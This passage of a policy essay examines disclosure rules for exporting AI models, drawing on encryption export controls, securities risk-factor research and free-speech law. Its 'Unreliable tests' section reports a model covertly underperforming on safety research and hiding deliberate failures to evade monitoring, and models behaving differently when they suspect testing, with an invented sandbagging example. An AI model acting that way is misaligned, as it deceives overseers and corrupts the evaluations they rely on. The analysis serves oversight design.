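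More sensitive products, such as encryption chips, large network equipment and tools for breaking into networks, need a classification from BIS. The company answers a technical questionnaire and can go ahead after 30 days if BIS hasn't objected, although BIS can pause the 30-day count while it gets more information. The company can usually supply customers in listed favoured countries as soon as it files its request. A coordinator at Fort Meade, Maryland, where the National Security Agency has its headquarters, also reviews the requests.

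The classification applies to the product, so the company doesn't need a new one for each customer, and resellers can rely on it. For the most sensitive products, the company must report its sales twice a year, with the recipients' names and the quantities sold. Some sales still require a licence, including sales of network-penetration tools to governments outside the favoured countries and sales of any product to a few embargoed countries.

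Mass-market products, which anyone can buy in a shop or online, face the lightest rules. A company usually classifies these products itself, and the stricter encryption controls then no longer apply to them. It has to complete the questionnaire only if a product has an unusual feature, such as an unpublished encryption method. Since 2021, companies haven't had to include most mass-market products in the annual report either, according to the law-firm alert *Commerce Eases Encryption Export Controls Reporting Requirements*.

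The questionnaire, BIS's *Supplement No. 6 to Part 742*, is much more specific than an arms-sale annex. It asks for the encryption methods and key lengths, the source code of any unpublished method, and how the product stops users from altering the encryption. The company must also compare its product with each criterion for the stricter categories and give exact figures. An AI form could copy this by printing the official threshold next to the space for each test result, so readers could see whether the model crossed it.

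The questionnaire has very little about the buyer beyond how the company markets a mass-market product. This makes sense for a phone app but not for model weights. A disclosure system for AI models could split the disclosure into a file on the model, which the developer completes once, and a shorter file on each recipient that needs one.

Under the encryption rules, a company needs a new classification if it changes the encryption itself or another feature that affects eligibility, but not if it only patches or renames the product. If it only lengthens the keys, it reports the new length and certifies that nothing else about the encryption has changed.

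The exemption for patches would be risky for AI. A small amount of extra training can change several of a model's abilities at once, and the developer has to test the model to discover those changes, whereas an engineer can read a key length from the design. A developer should have to rerun the main tests before certifying that an update is minor.

### Notices, approvals and reports

The encryption rules suggest three routes for AI transfers, which the table adapts as another illustration.

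| Route | Transfers covered | What the company files | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual notice | Weights of a model that exceeds the capability trigger; fine-tuning without the provider's monitoring | The full form, for each recipient | At least 30 days |
| Class approval | Hosted access to a model with reduced safeguards, for vetted organisations | One file on the model and one on the vetting rules, then recipients' names twice a year | 30 days for the class, none for each member |
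| Periodic report | Hosted access with full safeguards; models no more capable than open-weight ones | An annual summary of models, users by country, serious misuse and closed accounts | None |

Tavania's request for the weights would need an individual notice. The periodic report would cover its hosted access if the safeguards stayed on, and a class approval would cover it if its analysts needed a version that refused fewer hacking requests. A Canadian law firm that uses a chatbot to summarise contracts would appear only as part of a national total.

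Class approval has a precedent in chip exports. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes a voluntary programme that lets approved data-centre operators receive advanced chips if they follow strict compliance rules. For models, the vetting rules would matter more than any single name on the list. An official could sample a few members each year and check whether the company had applied the rules to them. For the most capable models, the company might also have to name new members within a few days of adding them.

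The Commerce Department has also considered sorting chip exports by quantity. A draft that Tom's Hardware reported in March 2026 would have simplified the process for orders of up to 1,000 advanced chips. Larger orders would have needed approval and a licence, and orders of 200,000 or more could have led to on-site inspections and a requirement to invest in American data centres. Quantity is a reasonable measure for chips because more chips provide more computing power, but it doesn't work for model weights because anyone who receives one copy can make more.

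The effect of the overseer's silence should also depend on the route. For a class approval of hosted access, it would be reasonable to let a transfer go ahead when nobody objects, as the encryption rules do, because officials who object later can still tell the provider to close the accounts. Officials can't recall weights once they have been transferred, so an individual notice for weights should accompany a licence application, and the transfer should wait until an official has read the form and agreed.

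## What could make such disclosures fail for AI models?

### Stock phrases

Delaying a transfer of model weights until an official has read a form achieves little if the form is uninformative. The arms-sale annexes for Greece and Egypt use nearly the same words about harm and protection. Companies' warnings to their shareholders also have a reputation for being generic. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, has required these warnings in annual reports since 2005 and has often criticised them for this.

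The risk warnings in annual reports are good evidence of how compulsory risk disclosures change over time, because thousands of companies write them every year and researchers can compare them by computer. Dyer et al. (2017) found that American annual reports grew longer, more repetitive and less specific between 1996 and 2013. New disclosure requirements explained most of the extra length.

Companies' warnings about AI also seem to be becoming more common without becoming more specific. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) used a language model to sort the passages on AI in 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 companies listed in Britain. The share of reports that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8 percent in 2020 to 41.2 percent in 2025. Of the 643 reports that did so in 2025, only 67 were substantive, meaning they explained how the risk arises and gave concrete controls,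 named systems or measurable targets. That proportion, about a tenth, has barely changed since 2023.

Most of the others went beyond pure boilerplate by naming an area of risk, such as new regulation, but didn't explain how it could hurt the company or what the company was doing about it. The quality ratings are approximate, because a language model made them. One human annotator labelled 474 passages to check the model's sorting. The model found 97 percent of the passages about risk, but 18 percent of the passages it labelled as risk were about something else.

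Reports that named an AI supplier scored much better, with 64.5 percent rated substantive, partly because the scoring counts a supplier's name as a concrete detail. The result is still useful to anyone designing a form, because people can't use a stock phrase to answer a question that requires a name.

Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, found a similar rise in more than 30,000 American filings, from 4 percent of companies in 2020 to 43 percent in 2024. They also read 444 sentences from 50 companies, including Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet, and none dealt with dangerous capabilities of AI. The biggest tech companies tended to attribute harms to other people's misuse. The filings only have to cover risks to the company and its investors, so the omission of dangerous capabilities is less damning than it sounds.

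Vague risk warnings persist partly because companies benefit from them. Cazier, McMullin and Treu (2021), in *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?*, studied how judges and SEC staff treat companies' risk warnings. According to the 2018 working paper, judges in 144 shareholder lawsuits were less likely to find a company's warnings inadequate if they were long and unspecific. Across 33,725 annual filings, SEC staff were less likely to question warnings that resembled those of other companies in the industry. Official guidance, however, is to keep warnings short and specific to the company. These findings are only correlations, but the incentive is easy to understand because a vague warning covers more of the things that might go wrong.

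A more detailed rule doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The SEC began requiring specific information about cybersecurity in 2023, and Haapamäki and Sihvonen still found uneven quality across 3,440 of the resulting disclosures. Companies also copy each other. Allen Matkins' *Boilerplate Risk Factors* describes a study by four law professors of Covid-19 warnings from 3,000 firms, which found that many had followed the firms that wrote first.

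Specific disclosures help readers, especially when they contain numbers. Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, counted the names, places, dates and amounts in the risk sections of 14,865 annual filings. Share prices moved more after filings with many of these details. The effect was small and came mainly from sums of money and dates. Analysts at Morgan Stanley give an optimistic and a pessimistic value for each share. Hope, Hu and Lu also found that the gap between the two values was a reliable guide to how uncertain the share price was only when the company's warnings were specific.

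Disclosures can therefore still work despite the danger of stock phrases, but the form has to be designed to prevent them. Most fields should require a number, a name, a date or a choice between fixed answers, and officials should send back any form filled in with generalities. Denying companies legal protection for vague warnings would also help. An overseer of AI transfers would probably read far fewer documents than the SEC does, but a low volume isn't enough by itself to prevent stock phrases. Arms-sale notices are fairly few too, and the people who write them still copy the template because nobody makes them stop.

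### Unreliable tests

A numerical disclosure is harder to fake with a template, but it can still be wrong. AI developers have supplied much of the evidence for this objection. GPT-6 Astra could hide deliberate failures when OpenAI told it to evade monitoring. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) that the model also did worse work on some safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10 percent of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16 percent when it was described as capabilities research. OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

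Models can also detect when they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models, replayed a hacking scenario in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Newer Claude models attacked less often than an earlier one but more often wrote that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to a real customer's network.

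If a model suspects it is being tested, it might refuse a harmful request that it would otherwise carry out, and the disclosure would then overstate its safeguards. The disclosure would also understate the dangerous capabilities of a model that deliberately performs below its ability in tests.

Suppose the invented model Larch 3 could break into 18 of 40 test networks but failed on purpose in half of those cases. It would score 9, close to the best open-weight model's 7. An overseer might conclude that sending Larch 3's weights to Tavania would add almost nothing to what anyone could already download.

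A model can fail a capability test on purpose, for example by pretending it can't break into a network, but it can't pass a test that is beyond its ability. A success is therefore good evidence of a capability, provided the model hadn't seen the answer beforehand, while a failure is much weaker evidence that the capability is missing. Even with a fully cooperative model, no successes in 40 attempts would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 7 percent.

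A disclosure should therefore present the measured capability as a minimum and include:

- the best result under any conditions, as well as the average
- whether the model's answers or written reasoning mentioned a test
- whether the score changed when testers described the task differently, or trained a copy of the model to do it
- the testers' own estimate of how much higher the true figure might be, and why

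The last item is a judgment, so the testers should put their names on it. If they can't give a useful estimate, they should say so rather than report a precise score without comment.

When tests are unreliable, a high score can still justify refusing a transfer or restricting it to hosted access, but a low score can't show that the weights are safe to hand over. The Army's tests in the 2015 anthrax case similarly couldn't show that a batch was dead. Before approving a transfer of weights, the overseer would therefore still need to be fairly comfortable with the recipient having a more capable model than the form describes.

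### The pace of releases

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) supports government approval before release but warns that administrative procedure may be too slow for AI. Jordan Rae Kelly, who worked on cybersecurity at the White House in President Trump's first term, made a similar point in CyberScoop's *Where's the Trump administration line on AI regulation?* Officials used to take days or weeks to decide whether to keep a software flaw secret for intelligence purposes. Kelly thinks that is no longer practical when AI can find flaws in seconds and attackers can exploit them in minutes.

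A 30-day wait would be awkward at the pace of releases seen in autumn 2026. Anthropic published system cards for new versions of its leading models on 1 September and 9 November, 69 days apart. If each version reached foreign customers 30 days late, they would have the newest one for only 39 of those 69 days. Google DeepMind's release on 18 November was its fourth model in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, by the model-testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026). At that rate, a 30-day delay would usually leave foreign customers about two models behind.

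Letting ordinary hosted access start without a wait, as the three illustrative routes do, would avoid most of this delay. A government installing its own copy usually has to wait for other things anyway. In the Tavanian example, six engineers would spend three months setting up the system, so a 30-day review could run while they prepared the building.

A developer could also file the part about the model before release. If OpenAI had sent an overseer the main test results for GPT-6 Astra with its August warning, the overseer would have had only the recipient left to assess when the system card came out in September.

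China's experience offers some support for review before release. According to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026), every AI service offered to the Chinese public must first pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. More than 700 large models had done so by the end of 2025, and Chinese developers have kept making progress. However, the total doesn't show how long each review took. China's rules also control what models may say, so passing a review doesn't prove that officials looked hard for dangerous capabilities.

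Fixes to safeguards need separate treatment, because delaying them would leave a known weakness open. A general emergency exemption would be risky, given how administrations have used emergency waivers for arms sales. A narrower rule could let a developer install any change that only strengthens the safeguards, then require the developer to send the overseer new test results within a few days.

The pace of releases is reason enough to abandon a blanket 30-day wait for every model and every foreign user. Weights should still be reviewed before they are sent abroad, since a government that waits a month for a model can still use it afterwards.

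### Open-weight models

Michael Daniel, President Obama's former cybersecurity coordinator, doubts that controls gain enough time to be worthwhile. CyberScoop cites a UK AI Security Institute estimate, current in July 2026, that open-source and foreign models are four to seven months behind the leading American ones. Daniel contrasts this gap with a lead of five or ten years, and suspects that restrictions hurt law-abiding defenders more than they slow adversaries.

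Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that denying access encourages foreigners to adopt Chinese models. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2 percent of traffic in late 2024. By 2026 they had about 61 percent of usage among the top models. Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think both build on Alibaba's Qwen.

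Graylin and Rosenwasser also point to announcements made just after the June export order. The Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day, under a licence that lets any business run the model on its own computers. The Japanese company Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". The timing is weaker evidence than they suggest, because a company can't train a leading model overnight. The order may have affected the marketing and perhaps the release date, but it can't have led the companies to build the models.

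The OpenRouter figures don't show that control is pointless either. Customers choose models for price and convenience as well as ability, and most of them don't want a model for hacking. A cheap model can be very popular and still be much worse at hacking than the best closed model.

The form's comparison with open-weight models addresses this by showing how much hazard a transfer would *add*. If the best open model did as well as Larch 3, refusing the transfer would achieve very little. The form should compare each dangerous capability separately, because open models' lag in biology or hacking could be much longer or shorter than the average of four to seven months.

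A lead of a few months can still matter. At the recent pace, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise roughly 5 to 8 points in four to seven months, about the improvement that would require a new notice under the illustrative upgrade rule. Software companies could use that time to repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool, but only if enough defenders had access to the better model. Denying it to a friendly country's cybersecurity agency could waste much of the benefit.

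A 30-day review would use up between a seventh and a quarter of the limited time available. An overseer should therefore give any refusal an expiry date, and the disclosure's section on reasons for a transfer should include what the customer would likely use instead. A foreign ministry that turns to a Chinese model may get a weaker hacking tool, but the United States would lose its chance to set conditions on how the ministry uses it.

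Open-weight models thus limit the case for review to the few closed models that are clearly ahead, for as long as they stay ahead.

### Secrecy

A form that is specific enough to help an overseer can also help thieves and competitors. Hope and colleagues used research spending to measure how much companies had to lose from revealing their secrets, and found that those with more to lose wrote less specific warnings. The stronger reaction in share prices also appeared only among companies with less to lose. AI developers spend heavily on research, so they are likely to resist detailed questions, and some of their reasons will be good.

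Neither public nor confidential reporting would suit every part of an AI transfer form, because the parts differ so much in sensitivity. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts California's public reports with the EU's reports to regulators. Outsiders can find mistakes in a public report, but it has to leave out anything dangerous, while a confidential report can include more but leaves few people able to tell whether the regulator did its job.

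| Part of the disclosure | Suggested readers | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The capability thresholds and deadlines | Everyone | A company can't follow a rule that it hasn't seen |
| The destination, the form of transfer and the main test results | Everyone | A success rate doesn't show anyone how to repeat an attack |
| Design details, prices and the customer's plans | Officials and congressional committees | A competitor could use them |
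| Working jailbreaks, weak points in the building, and intelligence on the recipient | Cleared officials and legislators, in a classified annex | An attacker could use them |

Publishing the main results might tell thieves which model is most worth stealing, but developers already publish similar results in their system cards. Revealing a working jailbreak is far more dangerous than revealing a percentage. Thieves would also want the full collection of forms, because it would show where weights are stored and how well the buildings are protected. The overseer should have to protect the collection at least as well as the weights are protected.

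Classified information can still leak. Mark and Scher explain that officials often avoid prosecuting leakers because a trial could reveal more secrets. Fewer people would need to read a short classified annex than a fully classified form, so the annex would be easier to guard.

The classified part can also weaken accountability. In the nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia, for example, Congressman Sherman found a blank page. To make such omissions harder, the public version should list every question that the annex answers, and a committee's staff should confirm that the answers are there. California's rule on deletions would also work well for commercial secrets. Secrecy is mainly a problem of sorting information, so disclosures can still work in a different form.

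### Favour and punishment

In June 2026 the Commerce Department decided that Anthropic's models were dangerous, wrote the order, judged the company's response and chose when to lift the restrictions. An official who controls all of these steps can help a friend or punish an enemy while revealing little. The Center for American Progress also fears that an administration could secretly require changes to what a model will say before allowing its release.

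There was some reason to suspect that the order was a punishment. Rozenshtein points out that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable hacking abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, publicly welcomed the order. This doesn't prove the suspicion, and the Center for American Progress accepts that the order may have been legitimate. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* complains more modestly that the government's bad relationship with Anthropic makes the motive hard to judge, because the decision wasn't based on a formal test or agreed threshold.

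The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the President a clear but temporary power to restrict a model. Whatever law the President used, the government would have to disclose the restriction, and the company could challenge it in court. Congress might also be able to override it.

Mandatory disclosure is probably the most valuable of these protections. If officials have to name the equivalent models and give their test results, they also have to explain why they restricted one company's model and not a similar one. They could still give a false explanation, but rival companies and committee staff would have specific claims to check.

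Court review would have to be quick to be useful, since the June order ended before a judge could rule on Legion LegalTech's lawsuit. Judges aren't well placed to assess a hacking test, but if there is a written record, they can decide whether officials had evidence, followed the procedure and treated similar companies alike.

Letting Congress override a restriction would be a weak check, because the President who imposed it could veto a resolution to lift it, as can happen with resolutions to block arms sales. Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to overturn the veto. An automatic expiry date would be more effective. For example, a restriction could lapse after 60 days unless Congress extended it, so the President would need Congress's support to keep it in place.

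Other critics fear that a formal review would make licensing harder to remove. Graylin and Rosenwasser, who favour more domestic regulation, accept that heavy rules can slow a fast-moving field and protect established companies, which can afford more testers and lawyers. An office set up to review dangerous models also has a reason to keep finding models to review.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) replies, in effect, that licensing already exists. It complains that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get approval. Only days before the June order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models after an outside assessment, with protection against favouritism. Anthropic is large enough to cope with such a system, so smaller developers may see it differently.

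Written rules are easier to challenge than private requests, but they are also harder to remove. A new President could abandon an informal practice in a day, whereas repealing a statute takes an act of Congress. The encryption rules offer some reassurance, because officials dropped the 30-day review for many products in 2010. An AI law could make such loosening more likely by expiring after a few years unless Congress renewed it. Even while the law was in force, a trigger based on capability would exempt most small developers.

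The risk of misuse is serious enough to make disclosures fail if the executive writes them for itself and nobody else reads them. If the developer describes the model, independent testers check the results, and committees of both parties receive the form, the same risk is one of the better arguments for having a disclosure.

### Free speech

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objects that export controls on AI models restrict speech. It made a similar argument in the 1990s, when the US government treated encryption software as a weapon. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper about it, but the State Department required him to get a licence first. In 1996, a federal court in California agreed that his source code was speech.

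An appeals court also sided with Bernstein in 1999, but its reasoning covered readable source code, not object code. Mark and Scher note that this ruling isn't binding. Two other appeals courts have since treated code as partly expressive and partly functional, so a government can have more reason to regulate what a program does than what it communicates.

Mark and Scher think courts would probably treat weights like object code. Researchers discuss training methods and write them in readable programs, so those are likely to be protected, but people don't read trillions of weights to learn a developer's opinions. The argument is plausible, but it would apply more easily to a private delivery of weights than to a researcher's publication of them for others to study.

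For a sensitivity disclosure, it matters whether software is published or sent to a particular recipient. EFF's precedents are strongest for people who publish software to everyone, and the export regulations already exempt much published software. Harvard Law Review connects that exemption with the First Amendment's protection of free access to information. Sending a copy of Larch 3 to a Tavanian government data centre is much less like publishing. But if only transfers to particular recipients required disclosure, the largest transfer of all, releasing the weights to the whole world, would need none.

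Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that people produce with a model, much as they protect other tools for expression, without giving the model any rights of its own. The Supreme Court has also protected readers, ruling in 1965 that Americans had a right to receive foreign propaganda by post even though its authors were abroad. American users who lose access to a model may therefore have a stronger claim than foreign users outside the country. The June order in practice took access away from Americans, which a licence for one foreign recipient wouldn't do.

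Private bargaining over a model's refusals is harder to defend. In *Algorithmic Prior Restraint*, speechmap objects that the Commerce Department reviewed the filters on Fable 5 without publishing a standard or providing a way to contest the result. A filter that blocks working hacking code threatens free speech much less than one that blocks political criticism, but outsiders can't easily tell what officials asked for. The form should therefore record every change to a model's refusals that the government requested, and only the technical details should go in the classified annex.

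Courts are also more likely to accept a licence that affects speech if the rules limit officials' discretion. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to act within a short, fixed time, go to court to stop a film, and get a prompt ruling. An AI law with similar terms would be legally safer than one that let officials delay indefinitely. Mark and Scher add that Congress would need to pass a new law, because courts are reluctant to find sweeping new powers in old statutes.

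A licence requirement for sending weights privately to a named foreign recipient would probably survive a free-speech challenge. Courts would be much more likely to reject a requirement to get permission before publishing weights or answering ordinary questions.
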